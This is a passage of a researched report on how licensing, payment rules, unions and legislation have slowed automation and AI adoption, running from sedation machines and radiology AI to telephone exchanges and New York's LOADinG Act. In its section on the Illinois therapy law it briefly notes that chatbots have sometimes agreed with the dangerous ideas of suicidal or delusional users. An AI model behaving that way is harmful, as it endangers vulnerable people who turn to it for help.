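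Employers on the Pacific coast have had the right to automate terminals since 2008, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025). By 2022 only three container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had used it on a large scale. In 2023 the ILA's leader showed a video that attributed the loss of some 600 jobs there to automation. Most Pacific operators with permission to automate had decided not to, presumably because the equipment costs so much. The Atlantic ban on full automation has therefore probably prevented less automation than either side suggests. The rule requiring one operator per crane may matter more, because it applies to equipment that the ports are already buying.

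## How do occupational licences limit what machines may do?

A licensing law binds everyone, including the roughly four-fifths of employed Americans who hold no licence, whereas a dock contract binds only the employers who signed it. Licences go to people who have completed the required training and exams, so a machine cannot get one however well it performs.

Occupational licences limit what machines may do partly by reserving some tasks for licence holders. In most American states, a company would break the law if it let its software issue prescriptions without a licensed prescriber, even if the software always picked the right drug.

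Other rules let a machine do the work but require a licence holder to supervise it or sign off the result. This limits the time saved to the difference between how long the job takes and how long it takes to check. If a doctor needs five minutes to read a scan and four minutes to check a machine's reading, the machine saves at most 20% of the doctor's time, even if it never makes a mistake.

Payment rules can have the same effect even where using the machine is legal. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $100 for a scan that a doctor has read and nothing for one that only software has read. If the doctor costs $60 a scan and the software $5, the clinic makes $40 with the doctor and loses $5 with the software, so it keeps the more expensive method.

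### A sedation machine that few hospitals bought

Sedasys, a machine for sedating patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations, ran into all three. It fed the sedative propofol into a vein while monitoring the patient's vital signs. According to Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, clinics could use it without an anesthesia provider in the room.

The maker of the Sedasys sedation system, a division of Johnson & Johnson, applied for approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. An expert panel backed the machine by eight votes to two in May 2009, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*, but the FDA rejected it in 2010. The label of propofol, the sedative involved, reserved the drug for anesthesiologists, and the agency wanted more data from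 a trial with anesthesiologists in the control group. Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* reports the company's reply that the agency had never raised this before.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued against the machine and welcomed the FDA's rejection of it. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness. The second objection was serious, because propofol can quickly take a patient from light sedation to not breathing and no drug reverses it, but it also suited the anesthesiologists' interests.

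The company appealed, and the FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013. The FDA's approval summary (2013) limited Sedasys to minimal or moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or only mildly ill, and hospitals had to have an anesthesia professional immediately available. Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS* put the potential American market at 15 million procedures, but Gizmodo Australia reported that only four hospitals were using the machine by mid-2015. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016.

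*J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review) mentions both the anesthesiologists' campaign and a wider restructuring of the company's device business. The campaign probably explains part of the four years between the panel's vote and the approval, and some of the limits on use. It explains the poor sales less well, because the hospitals and colonoscopy doctors who bought the system did not need the anesthesiologists' consent.

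The machine sold poorly even though press reports put its price at about $150 per patient, against as much as $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. The clinic paid for the machine, but much of the saving went to insurers. Until 2017, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, included sedation by the examining doctor's own team in its fee for a colonoscopy, while an anesthesia provider could bill separately. A clinic that employed its own anesthesia staff could therefore lose income by switching. The machine also could not provide the deep sedation that many doctors and patients preferred. Payment rules and the machine's limitations seem to have mattered more after 2013 than the anesthesiologists' opposition did.

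### Online eye tests

One licensed profession opposed online eye tests even though another was signing off the results. In 2015 the Chicago company Opternative began selling a vision test that people took at home with a computer and a phone. An ophthalmologist, a medical doctor who specialises in eyes, reviewed the answers and signed a prescription for glasses or contact lenses.

Optometrists, who examine eyes in person and often sell glasses too, campaigned against online eye tests. In 2016 South Carolina's legislature passed a bill banning prescriptions based only on an online test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, objecting that it used health rules to stifle competition, but the legislature overrode her. Opternative, which sold online eye tests, sued, and several other states passed restrictions.

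Optometrists argue that people who can renew a prescription online may skip eye examinations, which can detect problems including glaucoma, which damages sight before the patient notices. Opponents of a ban on online tests reply that a healthy 25-year-old with broken glasses does not need a glaucoma check that day. A law could have required a full examination every few years and still allowed online tests in between.

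State laws were only one obstacle for Opternative. In 2017 the FDA warned the company that it was selling an uncleared medical device. Opternative, by then renamed Visibly, withdrew the test in 2019 and received clearance in 2022 for a test limited to adults aged 22 to 40. A safety regulator therefore kept the test off the market for about three years, even in states that had no law against it.

### Radiologists since 2016

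In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than radiologists could. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates this forecast from the advice, which also depended on matters outside Hinton's field. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton has since clarified that he was speaking only about image analysis.

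The forecast about image analysis was partly right. A model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017, and the FDA has since cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The advice was wrong:

- The number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade.
- Training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.
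- Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Works in Progress, using a lower figure of $520,000, finds a rise of more than 48% since 2015. American prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real increase was closer to 10%.
- Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days.

Licence, payment and liability rules restrict what AI can do in medical imaging. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA requires the maker of software that assists a doctor only to match products already on the market, while the maker of software that works alone must also show that it will reject scans it cannot read reliably. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. Digital Diagnostics, which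 sells an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, had to promise clinics that it would pay for the software's errors.

But demand alone would have kept radiologists busy. If the number of scans grows by a fraction g and AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each by a fraction r, the number of radiologists needed is multiplied by

(1 + g)(1 − r)

Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. For the same number of radiologists to handle the extra work, AI would have had to save 20% of their time. Jeff Chang, who co-founded Rad AI, claims that its report-writing software saves close to an hour a shift. That is about 11% of a nine-hour shift, so hospitals would still need about 11% more radiologists than in 2018.

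Some of this demand comes from the technology itself. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked faster, and doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The tools were also less useful than their test scores suggested. Most looked for one finding in one kind of image, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied the training data. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every alert. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* explains why rare diseases make this worse. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a tool is right 95%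 of the time for both sick and healthy patients, it raises about 50 false alarms for each real case.

Radiologists also do work other than interpreting images, which took only 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. The share is probably higher for a typical radiologist, because the average includes time spent teaching and performing procedures, which many radiologists do little of.

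A sign-off rule limits how much of radiologists' work AI can take over, because a doctor must still look at every scan. So far this rule has rarely been the main constraint. Radiologists were free to use assistive tools, yet only about 48% used any AI in 2024, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of those who had started using it reported a high degree of success. Demand and the tools' weaknesses therefore explain most of what happened to radiologists' jobs and pay up to 2025.

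The rules may still have influenced which tools exist. Companies had little reason to develop software that reads scans alone if hospitals could neither bill for it nor insure it. The effect of the rules should also grow as the tools improve. If software could safely read half of all chest X-rays without help, the requirement that a doctor read them would be the main reason radiologists still did.

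### Mammograms, with and without a second reader

A payment rule can also spread a machine too quickly. The FDA approved early software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, the clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

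A specialist's sign-off may not protect patients from the software's mistakes. In a 2004 experiment that Works in Progress describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found only about half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without prompts was healthy.

The newer software did much better in a large Swedish trial, which Gommers and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring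 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if this range ruled out a rate more than 20% higher, so it passed, but the 12% reduction could be chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers against 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

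Earlier results from the same trial showed 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That would mean about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000. Sweden can make this saving without changing any licensing law, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, and federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret it. The same software would therefore not reduce the number of readings there, although it might still find more cancers or speed up the one reading. The trial did not test whether AI could safely replace the last radiologist.

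### Therapy and patient care

Legislators began writing AI into licensing law in 2025. In August of that year, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, and for notes if the client consents. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

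The case for the Illinois law is that people seeking therapy may be suicidal or delusional, and chatbots have sometimes agreed with dangerous ideas. Therapists who harm clients can also lose their licences, a penalty that doesn't apply to chatbots. But therapists are scarce and expensive, and some people will get no help at all. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a chatbot built for therapy reported an average 51% drop in symptoms, though the comparison group was on a waiting list rather than seeing a therapist. The law also does little about people who discuss their problems with a general chatbot not marketed as therapy, which may be less safe than one designed for therapy.

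California took a softer approach with Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It bans them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licence holders, or to direct an unlicensed person in performing one. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

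Legislators weakened the bill considerably, deleting a requirement to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The California Hospital Association had urged legislators in May to vote no but later became neutral, its *Bill Tracker* (2026) shows.

The bill's author relied on a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they worked with a deliberately biased model. This is a good reason to worry about AI in hospitals, but it also shows that professionals who review a model's output do not reliably catch its errors.

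Newsom vetoed two stricter health bills the same day. One would have required a licensed professional to interpret the mental health questionnaires that AI scores, and he found its restrictions too broad. The other would have protected health workers from punishment for overriding AI and stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that this bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide clinical questions. California's clinicians therefore keep the final decision but gain no new protection if they disagree with the machine.

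The politics followed the pattern that Olson described, in which a small organised group asks for a rule and the public pays little attention. The California Nurses Association, the bill's official sponsor, presents it in *A.B. 1979* (2026) as a way to keep patient care in the hands of licensed professionals. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labor leaders had told Newsom that a package of nine AI bills, including a limit on dismissals by AI, would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. The nurses may still be right about safety, since a union can want to protect both patients and its members' jobs.

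### Prescriptions and legal advice

Utah, by contrast, lets a state office suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The list excludes addictive painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI works alone, and the company carries malpractice insurance for the system. A second pilot, with Legion Health, covers a short list of psychiatric drugs for stable patients.

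Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and patients who run out can become ill. The argument for keeping a doctor involved is that a renewal is also a chance to notice a new side effect or an overdue blood test. Reviewing the first 250 cases will catch common mistakes but could easily miss a rare one. An error that harms one patient in 5,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 250 cases.

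California has restricted lawyers' use of AI without banning it. Under Senate Bill 574, which takes effect in January 2027, lawyers may use generative AI for help but may not delegate the practice of law to it. They must keep confidential information out of it and take reasonable steps to check its output. They may not file a court paper with a citation they have not personally verified, whether it came from AI or another source, such as a human assistant (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). The citation rule is easy to defend because invented cases waste judges' time and can lose a client's lawsuit.

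Older laws against practising without a licence are a greater obstacle to software that advises the public directly. In 2023 DoNotPay planned to have its software coach a defendant through a traffic-court hearing, but dropped the plan after state bar officials warned its founder that he could be prosecuted. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, later made the company pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer.

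That case shows why a regulator might distrust such products. But many people who would use them have no lawyer, so their realistic alternative is to handle the case alone. A 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

### Do licensed workers use AI less?

Licensed professionals do not appear to be avoiding AI. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using it at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI at work, with use concentrated in professional, managerial and office jobs.

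These figures don't show whether licences limit AI use, because professionals do more of the reading and writing that AI can help with and might use it even more if their work were not licensed. The Korean survey also does not separate licensed from unlicensed workers. A better test would compare people in the same occupation in states that license it and states that do not. Employers' rules may also matter more than licences. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities Among Workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that employer restrictions and a perceived need for training were often barriers to using ChatGPT.

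Licence holders have a good economic reason to welcome AI as a tool and oppose it as a rival. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a will that takes four hours, and AI cuts the work to one hour. Until other lawyers lower their prices, the lawyer still earns $1,000. A company that sells the public equally good wills, with advice, for $50 would take away the lawyer's customers. If a rule bans the company but lets the lawyer use the software, the lawyer saves the time and keeps the customers.

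This reasoning applies best to professionals who own their practices. A nurse who works faster with AI earns no more per shift, and the hospital may decide it needs fewer nurses. In California the nurses' union sponsored AB 1979, while the state dental association opposed it and the radiological society opposed it unless amended. The split fits the theory, though doctors' groups may simply have feared more paperwork.

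The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth points out in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* that customers can sometimes bypass licensed professionals. Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a lease or a rash, and a licensing board can do little about a private conversation. Licensing is a much stronger barrier when a third party requires a licence holder's signature. A pharmacy will not fill a prescription written by a chatbot unless the state has made an exception, and Medicare will not pay for a scan that no doctor has read.

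## How much of the delay was caused by politics?

A machine can take decades to spread even when nobody opposes it. Working out how much delay a union, licensing board or legislature caused therefore requires an estimate of how long the same machine would have taken without them. Two labor-saving machines, the automatic telephone exchange and the automatic elevator in private buildings, come close to a test because their owners were mostly free to install them when they liked.

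### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

In the early telephone network, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted his calls. AT&T, which came to run about 80% of American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It switched over its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

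In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why AT&T took so long to automate its telephone exchanges. AT&T looked like an ideal adopter because it had capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. It was a monopoly, but regulators set its prices partly according to its investment, so it could use the cost of new exchanges to justify higher rates. Operators had some political support. Newspapers reported the job losses in each town, and representatives of the operators' union faced AT&T executives at congressional hearings. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute only a small part of the delay to this opposition.

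They attribute the first 30 years of delay mainly to how much of the telephone system depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. Dial service needed new telephones, new directories, different billing and customers willing to dial calls themselves. In big cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. AT&T also tested the machines from the early 1900s, but they did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

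Feigenbaum and Gross put this into a model. Each activity in the business combines its own task, such as billing, with one task that all activities share, which here is switching. In slightly simplified form, the running cost of an activity is

1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β (if both tasks use the same method)

Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Doing both tasks by hand costs 0.80. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.85, because the mismatch with manual billing costs more than the machine saves. Automating both lowers it to 0.50, but the company then has to pay for the whole change at once. It can therefore be reasonable for the company to wait years to adopt a machine that works.

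The other 60 years had a different cause. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, and the work of running a manual exchange grew much faster than the number of customers. If Q is the number of subscribers and the machine cuts the cost per possible connection from c to c′, the saving is roughly

(c − c′) × Q² / 2

A city with ten times as many subscribers therefore saved about 100 times as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Dial reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, then spread slowly through small towns as equipment improved and towns grew. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

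Britain and Australia, where government postal organisations ran the telephones, allow a rough comparison between public and private ownership. Britain took 64 years from opening its first automatic exchange to closing its last manual one (1912 to 1976), and Australia took 79 (1912 to 1991). AT&T, a private company, took 59, so even if state ownership explained the whole difference, it would have added five years in Britain and 20 in Australia. Australia's many remote settlements probably account for some of its 20.

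AT&T could also reduce its workforce unusually easily. Most operators were young women, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) cites company memos that reported turnover of up to 40% a year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring would keep only 22% of its staff after three years. AT&T's engineers expected dial to remove 70% to 80% of operators in large cities, and preparing each exchange took two or three years anyway, so attrition could have achieved nearly all of the reduction. In practice, exchanges needed temporary operators to fill in until the switch to dial. Railway firemen's jobs disappeared at 8% or 9% a year, and at that rate the same 78% cut would have taken 16 to 18 years.

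After a city changed to dial, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Young women who entered the labor market later found other jobs, such as secretarial and restaurant work, and their overall employment did not fall. The women who were already operators did worse, and they had reason to oppose the change but little means of doing so. Ten years later they were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations.

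The occupation as a whole kept growing. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 190,000 telephone operators in 1920 and about 420,000 in 1970, as call volume rose and hotels, hospitals and offices ran their own switchboards.

### Elevators in private buildings

Complete automation of an occupation is rare. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examines what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census. Several had disappeared, mostly because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Only the elevator operator disappeared largely because a machine took over the job.

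Even that took most of a century. Push-button elevators appeared in private homes and small apartment buildings in the 1890s. They answered one call at a time, and passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. According to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, engineers at the elevator maker Otis applied in 1925 to patent a fully operatorless system that could collect several passengers on one trip. Other designs from the same team kept an operator to start the car and work the doors. In the department store version, the car stopped at every floor so the operator could announce what was on sale there.

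Owners had a clear reason to buy automatic elevators. Otis estimated in 1927 that operators cost about $4,000 a year for a building with two elevators running day and night. Lee Gray's Elevator World history shows that the company used this saving, along with complaints about lazy operators, to sell the new system for apartment houses. Busy office buildings kept their operators. Power-operated doors existed by then, but Gray suggests they may not have been safe enough to run unattended.

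Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in a Dallas office building. The second date evidently refers to large buildings, since small operatorless elevators were already in use. About 25 years passed between Otis's design and its use in a busy building, and the reasons seem to have been mostly technical.

The jobs then went quickly. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (Realtime1960s, 1963), which reproduces a press report of the time, gives a union president's count of 35,000 elevator operators in New York in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. The Empire State Building, which had 100 operators, was about to start installing 58 automatic elevators for $2 million. Its owners planned to dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year for each of them. Even so, the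 owners had waited 13 years after Dallas.

Passengers also contributed to the delay. Some young women in New York would not board an automatic elevator until half a dozen other people were in it. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, draws a parallel between the public's early unease and driverless cars.

New York's elevator jobs shrank by about 9% a year, almost the same rate as railway firemen's jobs, but for different reasons. Building owners had to buy new equipment before they could dismiss operators, whereas the railways already had diesels and faced only the staffing rule. Elevator operators also had a union, but its president expected the occupation to disappear from the city within a decade. Congress was slower than private owners to give up its elevator operators.

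### Three things a union can do to an investment

Individual histories can't show what unions do to technology on average. Economists have tried to measure this across many firms, and their results conflict. Part of the reason is that a union changes several parts of the same calculation. In a simplified form, a firm buys a machine if

(1 − s) × n × w ≥ K

Here n is the number of workers the machine replaces, w is the cost of employing each one, and s is the share of the savings the union may later win through higher pay for the remaining workers. K is the yearly cost of the machine, including any disruption while staff adjust to it.

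Suppose a machine would replace ten workers who cost $50,000 each, and the cost of adopting it, K, is $520,000. The machine saves only $500,000, so the firm does not buy it. If a union raises pay by 15%, the saving rises to $575,000 and the firm buys it. But if the firm expects the union to claim a tenth of that saving afterwards, it would keep only $517,500 and does not buy. If workers trust the union's agreement with management and help the machine run smoothly, K might fall to $480,000, and the firm would then buy it.

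The second effect, which economists call hold-up, is that the union can demand part of the return once the firm has spent the money. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) found results that fit hold-up. It compared American companies where a vote to unionise narrowly passed between the 1980s and the early 2000s with companies where it narrowly failed. As in the study of close Brazilian mayoral races, the narrow margin makes the two groups comparable. Three years after the vote, the newly unionised firms produced 8.7% fewer patents, and the quality of their patents was 12.5% lower. They also spent less on research, and some of their productive inventors left.

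This study's design makes it the most convincing of the studies on cause and effect. But it measures inventions, and most firms that use a labor-saving machine did not invent it, so a company can cut its research budget and still buy robots.

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2023) found that countries with more labor-friendly institutions invested more in industrial robots. Institutions accounted for a substantial share of the differences in robot investment across a sample of developing and advanced economies. The link was stronger in industries where firms sink a lot of money into plants they cannot easily resell, which leaves them most exposed to workers claiming the returns, a problem known as hold-up. Presidente concludes that producers buy robots partly to protect their other investments from such claims. Fear of hold-up could therefore reduce spending on research,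 which depends on the people who do it, and increase spending on machines that replace people.

Comparing countries is a weaker method than comparing close votes. Countries with strong labor laws may also have older populations or larger car industries, and both encourage the use of robots. But the result is a reason not to assume that a strong labor movement means few machines.

Kostøl and Svarstad (2023) looked for the effect in Norwegian firms in *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*. Norway lets union members deduct their dues from taxable income, and changes to the deduction made membership cheaper for reasons unrelated to any firm's technology. Where membership rose as a result, firms moved away from routine work faster. Unions in Norway tend to raise the pay of lower-paid workers the most, which also gives firms more to gain from replacing routine jobs. This matches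 the first effect in the formula.

The remaining two studies concern workplace representation, which is often separate from unions in Europe. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a body representing employees were more likely to use robots and to use AI tools for analysing data, after allowing for differences such as size and industry. Representatives may make it easier to agree on training and new duties. The correlation could also arise because well-run firms both get on with their staff and buy modern equipment.

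Germany has the strongest form of such representation, the works council, which is elected by employees and has legal rights to information, consultation and a say in some decisions. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, combined a 2016 survey of employers with records on their workers. Workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than similar ones without, except where many employees did physically demanding work, in which case they had more. Councils seem to have welcomed machines that reduced physical strain and been warier of others, much as Pacific dockworkers asked for forklifts once their pay was safe.

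The studies do not support a general rule that organised workers slow the use of machines. Organised labour was associated with less invention and with less digital equipment in German workplaces with little heavy work, but also with more robots, a greater decline in routine work and, in the European survey, more use of early AI tools. Differences between bargaining systems probably matter as much as differences between technologies. When a union narrowly wins a vote at an American firm, the firm faces demands that its competitors do not, whereas most of a Norwegian firm's rivals also deal with unions.

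### What is known about worker representation and AI

The evidence on current AI is thinner. The European survey dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, when data-analysis software was far less capable than the systems on sale now. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, notes that few studies measure whether employers actually adopt AI. Most estimate exposure, which leaves out the legal, economic and social factors that determine how fast people adopt it.

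The review's figures for the United States and Denmark are not evidence that Danish unions held AI back, even though Danish workers are far more likely to belong to a union. American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while the economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. But the studies behind these figures measured different outcomes, and Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. The review also finds that established companies often change little about how they organise work even when individual employees get faster. This is the telephone problem again, and it can occur in companies without unions.

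German law may eventually provide a better test. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has been entitled to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The expert could slow a purchase by raising objections, or speed it up by answering the council's questions. Comparing similar firms with and without councils, before and after 2021, might show which effect is larger.

### The quiet adoptions that nobody recorded

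Histories of resistance have a selection problem, because strikes, vetoes and congressional hearings leave more documents for historians to write about than purchases nobody contested. Suppose 100 offices could use a new machine, ten of them fight over it for 15 years, and the other 90 adopt it as soon as it pays. Anyone who reads only about the fights will put the political delay at 15 years, when the average across all 100 offices is a year and a half.

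Avoiding this bias requires a list of every case, including the uneventful ones. Feigenbaum and Gross could make one for telephones because each company had to tell its customers when to start dialling. They and their assistants went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and identified 688 American cities that had changed to dial by April 1940, which they could compare with cities that had not. No equivalent list exists for power presses, sorting machines or office computers in government. The cases in the earlier sections come mostly from fights, so they give a reasonable idea of how long politics can delay a machine but a poor idea of how often it does.

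There is also a bias in the other direction, toward understating political delay. A manager who expects the union to refuse may never propose the machine, and a software company that expects a licensing board to sue may never build the product. This kind of delay produces no hearing or strike, and from outside it looks like ordinary caution. The studies of firms pick up some of it because they count machines in use instead of disputes, but the histories miss it completely.

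### The size of the political share

Political delay is best measured in cases where the machine was already in use nearby. The table shows three such cases alongside the two private comparisons.

| Case | Delay | How much a rule or union explains |
|---|---|---|
| Power presses for American banknotes | 23 years without them, 1889 to 1912 | 14 years under the hand-press law; a patent dispute began the gap |
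| Third pilot on United's 737s | 13 years, 1968 to 1981 | Most of it, since airlines elsewhere flew the aircraft with two |
| Firemen on diesel engines | At least 22 years after the 1963 award | Nearly all of it, but the engines themselves were not delayed |
| Telephone exchanges at AT&T | 59 years from first to last | Little |
| Elevators in busy private buildings | About 25 years from design to first use | Little |

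Where a law or a national agreement fixed the old way of working, it delayed the savings by between 13 and a little over 20 years. That is a long time in a working life but short compared with the ordinary delays in the last two rows. In two of the three political cases, the employer had the new machine all along and lost only the labor savings. Political barriers seem to be more effective at preserving jobs than at stopping employers from adopting machines.

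A single percentage for the political share of the delay would be misleading. Comin and Hobijn estimate that political institutions explain half of the variation in adoption speed, but this applies only to technologies with a close predecessor, and few of the technologies they studied replaced workers directly. Across all labor-saving machines, politics probably caused well under half of the delay, because most faced ordinary obstacles and only some faced organised opposition. For a particular machine in a particular office, politics can still account for nearly all of the delay.

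Government offices are more likely to be in that position than the firms in the statistical studies, which are mostly private. The formula for buying a machine assumes that the buyer keeps the savings. A factory owner does, so higher union wages give the owner more reason to buy robots. An agency director who saves $575,000 may see next year's budget cut by the same amount, so a pay rise for clerks gives the director little extra reason to automate. The Norwegian and robot results may therefore not apply to a city hall at all.

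Public employees can also seek a statute, which, as with the hand presses, is harder to undo than a contract clause. Hold-up matters less in government because there is no profit for a union to claim. The effect of trust may carry over best to government, since the postal unions accepted sorting machines under a promise of no layoffs.

Public agencies face the ordinary obstacles too, and have sometimes overcome them quickly. In the 1960s the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, began processing tax returns by computer because the number of returns was growing too fast for manual processing. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers, move work from local branches to central offices and reorganise much of the agency. Growth also made automation easier at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing and on the Pacific docks. An agency whose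 workload is flat has less reason to automate and nowhere to move the workers whose tasks are automated.

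## What are these barriers doing to AI in government now?

New York State has the clearest example so far of a legal barrier to AI in government. Since July 2025, its state agencies may not use an AI system that takes over duties their employees currently perform, even if nobody loses a job or any pay. The ban now also covers counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities. The ban comes from the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which began as a bill about accountability.

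### Four versions in fourteen months

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Steven Otis introduced the bill in June 2023. The original version would have made agencies disclose the automated systems they used in decisions about the public, assess each system before using it, and keep a person in control of important decisions, but it did not mention jobs. Gonzalez added the job protections on 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, the fullest history of the law. The institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the protections, but the bill texts support its account of what changed.

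Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2024 and, two months later, signed an amendment that rewrote it. The same thing happened a year later with a second bill. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if the legislature later amends it, and they negotiate those amendments in private.

| Version | Job protections | Rules on how agencies use automated systems |
|---|---|---|
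| December 2024 | State agencies may not move existing or future duties to automated systems | Human review, impact assessments and disclosure |
| February 2025 | Ban on moving future duties dropped, the rest kept until July 2028 | Human review and assessments repealed, public list of AI systems added |
| December 2025 | Extended to school districts and public universities | Human review and assessments restored for all levels of government |
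| February 2026 | Extended to counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges | Human review and assessments repealed again |

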